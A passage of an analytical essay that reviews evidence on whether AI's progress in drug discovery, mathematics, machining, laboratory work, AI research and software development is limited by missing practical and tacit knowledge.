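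Terwilliger and colleagues (2023) compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental data and found that even some high-confidence parts were wrong in detail. They concluded that the predictions are valuable hypotheses that speed up experiments but don't replace them. A predicted structure also usually shows only one shape, but many proteins change shape as they work. A drug designer who knows a protein's exact shape still doesn't know whether blocking the protein will help a patient, or what else the drug will do in the body.

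Researchers answer those questions in clinical trials. In *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?*, Jayatunga and colleagues (2024) counted the results up to the end of 2023. The table compares them with the industry's average success rates for 2011 to 2020, which the trade association BIO calculated.

| Phase | Main question | AI-discovered molecules | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|
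| I | Is it safe enough, and at what dose? | 21 of 24 (88%) | 52% |
| II | Does it seem to work in patients? | 4 of 10 (40%) | 29% |
| III | Does it work in a large trial? | No results counted | 58% |

AI-discovered molecules did clearly better in phase I. In phase II, there were four successes out of ten, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12% to 74%, so we can't tell from these data whether AI helped. We would expect these results if AI is good at designing safe, well-behaved molecules but not at predicting how diseases respond. The comparison is rough, though, because the AI companies chose which diseases and targets to work on.

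Even so, a higher success rate in phase I would be valuable. At the industry's usual rates, about 8% of drugs that enter phase I win approval. If phase I success rose to 88% and nothing else changed, about 13% would win approval. If phase II success also rose to 40%, about 18% would.

Later trials have had mixed results. Xu and colleagues (2025) tested rentosertib on 71 people with a lung-scarring disease. The company Insilico Medicine had used AI to choose both the drug's target and its molecule. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could breathe out an average of 98 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on placebo could breathe out 20 millilitres less. But only 18 people received that dose. Also in 2025, Recursion dropped a drug that its AI system had picked for a disease of the brain's blood vessels, after longer follow-up did not confirm early signs of a benefit.

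In December 2025, Takeda announced that zasocitinib had succeeded in two phase III trials for psoriasis. Nimbus and Schrödinger had designed it largely with physics-based simulation and some machine learning. This was a success for calculation. But regulators had approved another company's drug against the same target in 2022, before these trials began, so Takeda already knew that acting on that target could help patients. The trials mainly tested whether zasocitinib was a good molecule, and designing molecules is the part of drug development that computers are best at.

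### When the written problem is the whole problem

Most of these difficulties don't arise in mathematics. A well-posed problem contains everything the solver needs, so the result can't depend on unexpected behavior by materials, patients or markets. A failed attempt uses only computing time. A computer can also check a proof completely if someone writes it in a formal language such as Lean, where every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A reader of Cosmos Institute's blog suggests that mathematics and coding give AI something like a world to act in, where it can try something, fail and try again.

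AI has progressed very fast in mathematics. In July 2025, Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reports that the best score at release was about 5%. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. It then solved the one remaining problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared that the test could no longer distinguish between the best models.

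The first score was on the original 50 problems and the second on a corrected set of 43. Epoch AI (2026) says in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* that the correction dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, including those in easier tiers. So the two scores are not strictly comparable, but flawed problems can't explain most of a rise from 5% to 98%.

Unlike FrontierMath's problems, which have known answers, many of the more than 1,000 problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős are unsolved. In *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran a Google model on 700 that a public website of Erdős's problems listed as open. They addressed 13. The model produced apparently new solutions to five, and the other eight turned out to have solutions already in the literature. They concluded that these problems had stayed open because few people had looked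 at them, not because they were hard.

About 50 other answers were technically correct, but only because the model had interpreted the problem in a way Erdős clearly hadn't meant. So even in mathematics, the wording of a problem doesn't always fully specify it. A mathematician who knows the field can tell which interpretation makes the question worth asking.

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by a model it had not released. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that they include a result about the Riemann zeta function and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for one class of geometric objects. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. If Lean accepts a proof, mathematicians mainly have to check that the formal statement matches the paper's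 claim. OpenAI warns that the results without formal proofs could contain errors, and experts will need time to read them.

These results count strongly against the idea that AI systems can only repeat what people have written. They also show how fast AI can improve when general knowledge is enough and answers are easy to check. They are much weaker evidence about progress in drug development or manufacturing, because AI companies had unlimited opportunities to train on mathematics, where a model can test thousands of ideas in an afternoon. A phase III drug trial often takes years to test one idea.

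### Research productivity as a whole

If applying knowledge were the main limit on science, it might show up in the figures for whole economies. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity in many fields by dividing the rate of progress by the number of researchers. To keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years, companies needed about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. For the US economy as a whole, research productivity halved about every 13 years.

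This fits the bottleneck hypothesis, because each new idea may need more work before it functions in a real product. It fits equally well with the explanation in the paper's title, that people found the easier ideas first. Bloom and colleagues estimate the number of researchers from spending on research and development, which pays both for finding new principles and for making them work, and their figures don't separate the two.

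In the model by McNerney and colleagues, a decline in research productivity doesn't reveal whether a technology's parts affect one another. Each new attempt lowers costs by a percentage inversely proportional to the number of attempts so far, whether the parts interact or are independent. If the number of attempts per year grows steadily by 5%, research productivity falls by about 5% a year in both cases. Interactions make costs fall more slowly, but so does greater difficulty in improving each part on its own, and cost figures alone aren't enough to distinguish the two.

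The decline also need not slow progress. Chip makers kept up the pace for decades by hiring more researchers, and AI could do the work of far more researchers than any company could hire. This would help most where research can be done by thinking and calculating, and least where the extra researchers would all have to wait for the same few trials.

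## Practical tests of AI in workshops and laboratories

A few engineers and scientists have given practical jobs to AI models, or to people working with them, and recorded what went wrong. One of the simplest jobs was to plan how to make a small brass part.

### Planning a metal part

Adam Karvonen, an AI researcher who used to machine prototype parts for rocket engines, has given leading models the same task since the release of GPT-4. In *Frontier AI Models Still Fail at Basic Physical Tasks*, Karvonen (2025) asks for a detailed plan to make a metal part on a lathe, which spins the metal against a tool, and a mill, which spins the tool instead. The part has flat surfaces and threaded holes near one end, and a hole through its side near the other. He says most machinists would consider it routine.

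Most models failed at perception, before they reached planning. Those from OpenAI and Anthropic overlooked obvious holes in the part or described holes that weren't there. Gemini 2.5 Pro identified most of the main features in about one attempt in four. Its plans are more informative about planning ability, because they were full of mistakes even when it had seen the part more or less correctly.

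One mistake was in how to hold the part. Gemini usually suggested a collet block, a metal block with a sleeve that grips a round bar. The machinist would grip one end of the part, cut the flats and threaded holes at the other end, then turn the block by 90 degrees and drill the side hole. But the side hole belongs at the end inside the block, and the part turns with the block, so the block is still in the drill's way. To avoid this mistake, Gemini needed to track where things were after each step, not have more facts about brass or drills. Ten of the 22 surprises in von Hippel and Tyre's factory machines were failures of this kind.

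The other mistake was about bending. The part is more than ten times as long as it is wide, and machinists take special care once that ratio passes about three. The cutting tool pushes sideways on the part, which can then bend away from the tool or vibrate against it. Gemini did not mention this problem until Karvonen asked about it. It then recommended the textbook remedy, a tailstock, which supports the free end by pressing a point into it. On a thin brass part, that pressure can make the middle bow outwards, as a piece of dry spaghetti does when pressed at both ends.

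To make a part three-sixteenths of an inch thick, Karvonen would start with a three-quarter-inch bar and cut it to the final diameter in one deep pass. The tool then always pushes against thick, uncut metal. A bar four times as thick is 256 times as stiff, because stiffness grows with the fourth power of the diameter. Textbooks usually recommend several light cuts, and machinists learn this exception from mentors.

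Karvonen blames a lack of data, since machinists rarely write such things down, and that is probably part of the explanation. But the trick is easy to put into words, and the rule about stiffness is in engineering textbooks, so a model could in principle have worked out the trick. Gemini could probably have stated the rule but, like Gick and Holyoak's students, did not apply what it had learned.

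The test used one part and one judge, with no fixed marking scheme, and nobody tried to machine the plans. Karvonen has since tried newer models on the same part. He reports that they are somewhat better at seeing it, but that even Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in 2026, showed little or no progress in spatial reasoning.

Andy, a mechanical engineer at the company Amodo, ran a more structured test in 2026, reported in *Frontier models can (sometimes) plan how to machine simple parts*. Models planned how to machine two lathe parts from engineering drawings, and a program marked each plan with 30 to 50 pass-or-fail checks. The models produced some working plans for the simpler part but none for the more complicated one.

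Andy offered the models a bar of metal that was big enough to contain the part but left only five millimetres to hold it by, and every model correctly avoided it every time. They mostly put the operations in the right order, and they remembered to remove the support before cutting off the finished part. But they forgot steps that they had carried out correctly elsewhere, such as applying the support. Most of them usually failed to cut a couple of millimetres past the end of the part to leave room for the next tool. These mistakes look more like failures of attention and planning than gaps in knowledge.

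Small errors matter here because one wrong step usually spoils everything after it. Andy says even plans that scored above 95% usually contained at least one error that would ruin the part.

Andy also let the models review their own plans, sometimes with 20 lines of hints about common mistakes, but their scores did not improve. The models had only the same drawing and plan to look at, whereas a machinist who forgets the support gets feedback when the part bends.

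The two tests differ too much to show progress from 2025 to 2026. Andy's parts needed only a lathe, so the models never had to flip a part over in a mill, the step where Gemini's plan for holding the brass part failed. The models in his test also had to fill in a fixed format that listed what a plan should contain.

### Machining in simulation

A simulator can supply some of the missing feedback. *MillBill* (2026) describes a system in which a language model chooses the operations, tools and cutting speeds. Ordinary software then calculates the tool's path, simulates the cutting and compares the result with the design. If the result is wrong, the system corrects the plan and tries again, making at most three attempts in total.

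Its developers tested it on 100 parts from a public library. They also gave the same parts to language models that had to write their own programs for the geometry. The table shows the average share of the finished surface that was within 0.1 millimetres of the design.

| System | Surface within 0.1 mm |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B, writing its own programs | 7.9% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, writing its own programs | 83.0% |
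| GPT-6 Astra, writing its own programs | 94.3% |
| MillBill without a language model | 97.0% |
| MillBill with Qwen3.8-27B | 97.4% |

Qwen, a fairly small model that can run on a company's own computers, did worse by itself than leaving the metal uncut, which would have scored 10.6%. It did best of all inside MillBill, but it added little, because the same software with no language model, following a standard plan based on workshop practice, scored only 0.4 percentage points less. People had already built most of the necessary knowledge into the software, much as chip manufacturers did with their design programs.

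GPT-6 Astra's score matters more for the bottleneck hypothesis, because the model had no special machining software, no feedback on its programs, and a budget of only two dollars per part. At a stricter tolerance of 0.05 millimetres, it did slightly better than MillBill, with 90.2% against 89.3%. So a general model can now get most of the geometry right for parts of this kind. But it received an exact computer model of each part, so it did not have to interpret a picture. The models that wrote their own programs mainly made mistakes in converting coordinates when they turned a part onto its side, and in allowing for the size of the tool.

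But the simulation leaves out how the machine holds the part, and whether the part bends or vibrates. It could not have detected either of Gemini's mistakes with the brass part. Six of the 100 parts were too long for a typical machine of this type, and the developers kept them in the test because their software doesn't check for that. The average also doesn't show how many parts would have been usable, since a part can be scrap even if only 3% of its surface is wrong.

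This is a problem for training as well as testing. A model could practise in this simulator millions of times and become excellent at calculating tool paths without learning that it has to clamp the part somewhere. Developers can add clamps and bending to the simulator, but they first have to know that these matter. Karvonen notes that software simulates machining unusually well and many other manufacturing processes have no good simulator.

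### Recognising parts and controlling robots

Other researchers have tried to separate models' errors in visual perception from gaps in their knowledge. *FORGE* (Jian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on pictures of screws, nuts, washers and other parts. The models had to identify the wrong part in a batch, the part that didn't fit an assembly, or surface damage.

Jian and colleagues conclude that models mainly lack knowledge about manufacturing, rather than the ability to locate things in a picture. When they labelled the parts with letters and asked where a given part was, four of the five models answered correctly more than 97% of the time. The models could also usually identify which part was missing from a set, but they identified a missing flat washer only 23% to 60% of the time. They often detected that some washer was missing but could not identify which kind.

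The evidence for this conclusion is mixed. A model can point to a washer without seeing how it differs from another washer, so the labelling test doesn't rule out poor perception. The models also did badly on surface damage, which looks like a failure of perception. They scored between 9% and 28% without examples, compared with 20% for guessing, and worked examples raised the best score to only 47%. The pictures were also partly artificial, because Jian and colleagues used a computer to add the damage to three-dimensional scans.

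*BenchCAD* (2026), a set of tests on computer models of gears, springs, brackets and similar parts, supports the same conclusion. It reports that leading AI models usually reproduce a part's outline roughly but get its internal structure wrong. A picture shows the outline most clearly, but to get the inside right, an AI model has to combine what the picture shows with some knowledge of what the part is for.

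When a model does lack the facts, there are fairly easy remedies. *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models routinely invent numbers when asked about machining, and proposes having them look the numbers up in a structured database instead. Jian and colleagues gave a small model extra training in finding the wrong screw in a batch, then tested it on nuts, which it had not been trained on. The training nearly doubled its accuracy on nuts, to about the level of a model 78 times its size. Screws and nuts are similar, so this is near transfer, but a company would still save a lot of work if it had to collect data for only one of them.

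High reliability is hard to achieve in tasks with many steps. *Embodied AI for Smart Robotic Cells in Manufacturing Applications* (Gupta, 2025) gives the example of a robot that gets 99% of its steps right on a part that takes 200 steps. The robot will make an average of two errors per part. If the errors are independent, only about 13% of parts will have none. Under the same assumption, making 90% of parts without an error would require a failure rate of at most about one in 1,900 steps. Gupta says many applications need error rates below one in a million, and that reaching them through data alone would require an enormous and expensive dataset.

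Like the engineer on the coating line, Gupta recommends starting from known physics, so that the system doesn't need experiments to learn that pressing harder on a panel bends it more. He has a financial interest in this approach because he co-founded a company that sells factory robots, but his arithmetic applies to anyone's robots.

AI has improved at controlling robots faster than Karvonen's experience with the brass part might suggest. Anthropic tested how well its general models can control several kinds of robot, and the combined score rose from 0.115 for Claude Opus 4 to 0.389 for the later Claude Mythos Preview. On a good run, a model with no special training in robotics can write its own tools and slowly walk a four-legged robot through a maze. Models still can't control a humanoid robot without a separate program that has learned how to move it, and they often fail. Anthropic ran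 these tests on its own models, but the results are evidence that general models can make progress on physical tasks.

### Beginners in a biology laboratory

An AI model that can't do laboratory work itself can still advise a person who does. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial of such help with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. The participants worked on five tasks that together resembled the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, because biosecurity researchers worry that AI could help beginners do this. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks and worked without human guidance. Everyone could use the internet, and about half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

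The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6%).

Nine completions are too few to show whether AI helped. The ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it is 0.79, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI making success about a quarter as likely or more than twice as likely. Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming that about 19% would succeed without AI and 40% with it. They calculate that, with so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a real doubling of the odds.

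The trial is much more informative about how far beginners can get with AI's help. Four successes out of 77 suggests a true rate of at most about 13% under these conditions. Experts and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% for the group with AI. The trial can't rule out that AI doubled the odds, but it shows that models from mid-2025 did not bring most beginners close to finishing in eight weeks.

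After seeing how few people had finished, Hong and colleagues decided to combine the results from all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI makes a person about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 86% probability that AI helps at all. This is weaker evidence than a planned comparison, because they chose the analysis after seeing those results and it assumes that the tasks have something in common. People with AI got further through nearly every task, even when they did not complete it. In cell culture, 69% of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55% of people without it, and those with AI succeeded about six days sooner.

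Several things seem to have gone wrong. The models often gave wrong answers when a task required exact choices, which suggests their knowledge was incomplete or unreliable. Beginners could not always recognise a wrong answer or think of the right question. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video shows what a technique looks like. People who used AI more did not do better at cell culture.

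More than half of the beginners without AI managed cell culture, which Hong and colleagues had expected to be hard because biologists normally learn it from a mentor. This result doesn't fit the usual account of tacit knowledge. The beginners could try as often as they liked, and some combination of videos and practice was evidently enough.

The models had done far better on written tests. Hong and colleagues cite some in which leading models outscored experts at planning experiments and at laboratory troubleshooting, where the model has to explain why an experiment failed. But an expert writes the questions in technical language and chooses which details to mention, while a beginner with a dish of dying cells has to notice those details first. A well-written question makes the problem easier, as did the hint that Gick and Holyoak gave their students.

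Models score lower when written tests are made more realistic. *LABBench2* (2026), a harder version of an earlier biology test, requires models to write their own answers and often to find information in files. Accuracy was 26% to 46% lower than on the earlier version, depending on the model. Some of that drop may be because models could no longer guess from a list of answers.

The trial's results may also be out of date, because participants mostly used models released in the first half of 2025 and later ones may give better advice. The trial was still quick by the standards of the field. *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research* (2026) reports that the median randomised trial in medical AI tests a model released 21 months earlier. Practical trials with people take so long that their results nearly always describe models that companies have already replaced.

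### A laboratory that runs itself

The beginners may have limited the results of that trial. In an automated laboratory, robots carry out the experiments, instruments measure the results, and software uses those results to choose the next experiment.

In the A-Lab at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, robots mix powders, heat them and examine the product with X-rays. Software trained on published recipes suggests what to try, and other software identifies the product from its X-ray pattern. In 2023, the lab's developers reported that in 17 days it had made 41 of 58 target compounds, which they described as new.

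Other chemists, including Robert Palgrave and Leslie Schoop, re-examined the published patterns and argued that the automated analysis was unreliable and that the laboratory had not discovered any new materials. They thought that in many cases the software had assigned different metal atoms to separate positions in the crystal, when the atoms were probably mixed at random. If so, the product was a compound that chemists already knew.

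The dispute is more about whether the software correctly identified the results than about whether robots can mix and heat powders. If it did not, the laboratory had plenty of feedback, but some of it was wrong. More experiments would not fix this, because the same software would misidentify their results too. Drug companies have a similar problem when they test more molecules on a poor model of a disease. The problem is easier to correct in materials science, where a chemist can check a sample with a better instrument within days.

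### Answering open research questions

AI research should suit AI agents much better than chemistry or machining does, because an agent can write the code, run the experiment and read the result without doing any physical work. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested whether this advantage is enough for agents to produce good research.

One test used the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. The first question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the second was about detecting when new data differ from the data a model learned from. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days to answer each question, with $3,000 for its own use of the model and additional computing power for experiments. It could not look up the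 answers because the papers were unpublished. The researchers who wrote the papers graded the results.

The agents did all the engineering. They read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments, and repaired almost everything that broke, including four rented machines that kept crashing. Before the test, nine of eleven colleagues predicted that the agents would get stuck on errors. The original researchers found the agents' early ideas reasonable and similar to their own first ones.

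But they scored the finished papers two and one out of six, both clear rejections. The agents had tested promising ideas on small or artificial datasets, then given up on them. The agent working on personas planned to spend 42 hours exploring but settled on an approach after five. The other tried six approaches in 14 hours, dropped them all with 110 hours left, and wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work. Viet Nguyen, one of the original researchers, called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

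Kirgis and colleagues had told the agents to get reviews of their drafts from other AI systems, and these reviews raised many of the same objections as the human experts did. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding qualifications and narrowing their claims, but neither started again. Kirgis and colleagues mostly describe this as a lack of judgement and creative problem-solving, though some think the agents had become locked into their first conclusions.

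They also repeated the test on one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, in case the original software had held the agent back. The new agent found better data, but otherwise had much the same problems. It spent almost all of its $3,000 in just over two days, leaving little for writing the paper, while the Claude agents left more than half of their money unspent.

These results call for caution. Kirgis and colleagues studied only two questions, and the graders knew that an AI had written the papers. The graders had spent months on their own answers, whereas the agents had six days, and nobody tested what a good human researcher could do in that time. The agents had to submit a paper, so they could not report failure instead. Some of the project's leaders are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself explosively, which they acknowledge in the paper. Still, Kirgis and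 colleagues released the reviews and offered to let other experts judge the work, and the agents' own reviewer agreed that the papers were not good enough.

The agents were weakest at research taste, which is also where Forethought concedes that companies have little data. A company could try to train for it with reinforcement learning, using AI reviewers as the automatic score. Kirgis and colleagues see some promise in this, since the reviewers correctly rejected the papers. But both papers were bad, and a reviewer that rejects everything would have looked just as accurate, so the test can't show whether these reviewers would recognise a good paper.

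Good feedback also helps only if a model can learn from it. Kirgis and colleagues mention an Epoch AI experiment in which Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro played a complicated board game 30 times and could keep notes on what they had learned. The models did not get any better at the game.

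## AI in ordinary work: field data and surveys

Kirgis and colleagues had the resources to study only two research questions, but companies that use AI every day have records of thousands of tasks. Software companies have some of the best records because their tools log every change to the code. If the bottleneck hypothesis is right, AI should help least with work that depends on facts about one project.

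### Developers who knew their code

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by the research organisation METR. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks on large open-source projects they had worked on for five years on average. The researchers randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most developers used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

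The tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They had expected AI to shorten the tasks by 24%, and afterwards they thought it had shortened them by 20%.

Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes, including unwritten knowledge about the project. One developer said the model lacked information about the data the code would have to handle, so it had no basis for keeping a particular line for "this weird case of backwards compatibility". Another said AI often behaved like someone new to the project.

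AI helped more when the developers were new to something. One said it saved three hours on a first attempt at using a feature of Git, the standard program for tracking changes to code. Another learned from AI about a useful function in their own project. AI slowed developers down most on the kinds of task they had done before.

This fits the bottleneck hypothesis, but a simpler explanation is that people differ in how fast they work without AI. Suppose a task always takes an hour with AI, including checking the result. A newcomer who would otherwise need two hours saves an hour, while an expert who would need 50 minutes loses ten, even though AI is equally good in both cases. Becker and colleagues also warn that their analysis of causes is speculative, because they looked at 21 possible causes in a small sample.

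Some of the failures had little to do with unwritten knowledge. In early trials on several of these projects, AI working alone often got the core of a task right but left out tests and documentation, or broke the project's style rules. Many such rules must be written down, since software can check them automatically.

METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reports that tasks took the original developers 18% less time with AI (95% confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less time (from 15% less to 9% more).

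METR thinks these figures probably understate the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which may have discouraged people from doing tasks without AI.

The change from slower to faster is mild evidence against a lasting bottleneck. Better general tools seem to have helped even though much of what the original developers knew about their projects was presumably still unwritten. But only ten of those developers took part, and they chose which tasks to submit.

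### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests per engineer. A pull request is a proposed change to a program, which colleagues usually review before they merge it into the main code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the company from January 2024 to April 2026.

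By April 2026, the average active developer was making 44.3 pull requests a month, or 2.09 times as many as in early 2025. To estimate how much of this was due to AI, He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after that developer started using it. They then subtracted the change in output over the same months among coworkers whose use of AI had not changed. Their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46.

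That number is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it. Two stricter methods estimated the average effect of adopting AI at only about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate an effect that grows over time.

The result most relevant to the bottleneck hypothesis is that adopting AI raised output more in newer projects than in older ones. In projects the company had started since 2022, output rose by 44%. In older ones the estimated increase was 12%, but the true effect may be zero. The difference between the two groups was statistically significant. One possible explanation is that old code tends to depend on decisions that nobody wrote down, made by people who may have left. But the newer projects also used more modern programming languages and tools, and He and colleagues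 couldn't fully separate the two explanations.

The gains also took time. Developers made about 1.5 times as many pull requests after three months with AI, and twice as many after nine. They may have been learning which tasks to hand over and which facts about the code to include in their instructions. If so, the gains grew because people got better at supplying local knowledge. However, the models also improved during those months. He et al. tried to measure the effect of each new model, but an invented release date in a month with no release seemed to have as large an effect as the real ones.

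A pull request is a proposed code change that someone still has to evaluate. At the company, the number of pull requests per reviewer doubled. The share reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. People also wrote fewer comments when they did review.

The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise. We might have expected it to rise if human reviewers had been supplying knowledge that AI lacked, so this is some evidence against the hypothesis. However, a weak design can remain in a program for years before anyone decides it was a mistake.

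### From more code to more products

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier, because by 2026 many people who seemed not to use AI were using it privately. The table gives the combined effect of three generations of tools, from programs that complete a line of code to agents that work alone.

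| Activity | Multiple of the expected level |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases (finished versions for users) | 1.3 |

Developers wrote about 17 times as much code but released only 30% more software. AI often writes more lines than a task needs, so the first row overstates the gain, but the increase is also smaller for releases than for commits.

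Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the work people still do, such as reviewing code and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one does little to make up for a shortage of the other. For example, if code and reviewing are equally important and the amount of reviewing stays the same, doubling the amount of code at this elasticity raises final output by 21%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%.

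Economists also call this a bottleneck, but it is not quite the one in the bottleneck hypothesis. A reviewer may be slow because they have to check a change against things only they know about the project, or just because they have 17 times as much code to read. Only the first reason would support the hypothesis, and data from GitHub can't show which is more common.

Demirer and colleagues found that new apps had become more common overall across four large marketplaces for apps and other software, but total use of new apps in the three months after launch had not increased in any of the four. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. If the apps are poor because AI makes it easy to build ones that nobody wants, their developers lack knowledge about customers rather than code, as Reed would expect.

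### How companies teach AI a new job

AI companies mostly add skills one kind of work at a time. They build reinforcement-learning environments for particular tasks, as Mechanize does, and pay experts for examples, as OpenAI did with former bankers. They also use records of ordinary work. *Labor as Capital* (Cullen, Li and Li, 2025) describes customer-service models that learn from recorded calls, with the best agents' calls labeled so that the model can copy them. Other software records an office worker's screen and learns to repeat routine tasks. A hospital system in New York trained a medical model on ten years of its doctors' and nurses' notes.

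Cameras can capture skills that people can't explain. Monumental AI, a Dutch company that makes bricklaying robots, started by interviewing bricklayers, according to La Nación's *El desafío de aprender de la experiencia humana*. The bricklayers often gave answers like "I've always done it this way". But in hours of video, the company noticed that bricklayers vibrate their hands slightly as they press a brick into the mortar. This pushes mortar into the brick's pores and strengthens the bond, so the company built the same movement into its robots.

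The bricklayers' skill was tacit in Polanyi's sense, but like the short wire in the TEA laser, it was visible to anyone who knew where to look. Thousands of photographs of finished walls would not have revealed it. This supports Reed's distinction between records of results and records of how people got them, but also shows that companies can sometimes collect the missing records fairly easily. We can't tell from one gesture how much information the cameras missed, such as how wet the mortar felt.

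Other knowledge, such as why a manager trusts one customer more than another, leaves no visible trace. La Nación describes a different approach for such cases, in which experts grade the AI's work and the model gradually learns to meet their standards without anyone having to state them.

Reed treats such task-by-task training as a sign that skills transfer poorly, but companies might pay for it even if skills transferred fairly well. Suppose it costs $10,000 to build an environment that fixes a common bookkeeping mistake, and the next general model would fix the same mistake in a year. A company with thousands of bookkeeping customers would pay to fix it now. Cullen and colleagues similarly argue that a very capable future AI might be able to learn a workplace by itself, but that giving it examples from experts would probably be more efficient.

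So this training shows that models don't transfer knowledge well enough to make examples worthless, but it doesn't show how large the shortfall is. The controlled comparisons of models with and without extra training are better evidence of its size. Companies' records could also help if they showed whether each new job required fewer examples than the last.

### What workers know that nobody has written down

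Cullen and colleagues also surveyed 1,039 full-time workers in the United States in early 2025. They asked about expertise that was missing from the employer's documents and training materials and might be lost if the worker left. In areas such as dealing with clients, managing projects and analysing data, more than 80% said they had at least some of this expertise, and at least 40% said they had a lot.

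These answers may be too high, because people like to think they would be hard to replace. The sample was also unusual, since 72% of the respondents managed someone. And firms already cope when people leave, so a competent newcomer can evidently learn much of this knowledge. The survey suggests that AI would have a lot to learn in a typical office, but it doesn't show how long that would take.

Some of the knowledge is written down rather than tacit. Around 60% of the workers had work-relevant information in personal emails or chats, and a similar share had some in their history with AI tools on personal accounts. An AI system could read all of this if the workers allowed it.

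Workers may not want to share what they know if it could be used to train AI. Cullen and colleagues showed half of the participants a video explaining that employers can use records of people's work to train AI. The other half saw a similar video that did not mention this. An index of unwillingness to share knowledge was 35% higher in the first group. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Hidden Economics of Workplace AI* describes a later version of the study in which participants could earn $10 by letting researchers train AI on their survey answers. Of those who had seen the video about AI training, 41% refused, compared with 25% of the others.

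Survey answers are much less valuable than a career's worth of expertise, so these figures are a poor guide to what would happen in a real firm. But workers have good reason to withhold their data. Cullen and colleagues point out that if several people know much the same things, each one who sells their data makes the others easier to replace. In their model, workers do better if they own the data together and negotiate as a group. Forethought recognises that workers' resistance could obstruct its recording plan, and Meta employees have already strongly opposed a programme that logs their typing and mouse movements to train AI.

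Ford seems to have learned the value of such knowledge after losing some of it. According to TechRadar's *AI has exposed the biggest knowledge gap in business*, the carmaker rehired 350 veteran engineers because AI and other automated systems had failed to catch manufacturing problems. The case is only an illustration, because the article was written by an executive at a company that sells training software and doesn't explain what the engineers knew that the systems didn't. Ford has also asked the engineers to train younger staff and reprogram the AI tools, so both may soon acquire some of the missing knowledge.

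### Paid freelance work

Freelancers usually start without knowing their client's business, so testing AI on their work puts it at less of a disadvantage in local knowledge. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that uses real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, video animation and data analysis. The test has 240 projects from 358 freelancers, worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder. Epoch AI's online summary, also titled *Remote Labor Index*, puts the work at more than 6,000 hours, or about 25 hours per project. Human judges compare AI's work with a professional's, and AI passes if its work is at least as good.

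| System | Projects passed |
|---|---|
| Best system when the test came out | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |

The later scores come from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. (The Decoder gives 16.1% for Fable 5.) The best score rose from about six projects to 38 in less than eight months. Some of the improvement may come from better software around the models, since the Center used a stronger set-up for the last three.

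AI still failed about 84% of the projects, but this is weak evidence that it lacks local knowledge. The projects are self-contained, so the client's instructions and files should include what a freelancer needs. The failures are better evidence about whether AI can fit many details together once it has them. For example, an architect's drawing has to satisfy the client, match the other drawings and open correctly on the client's computer.

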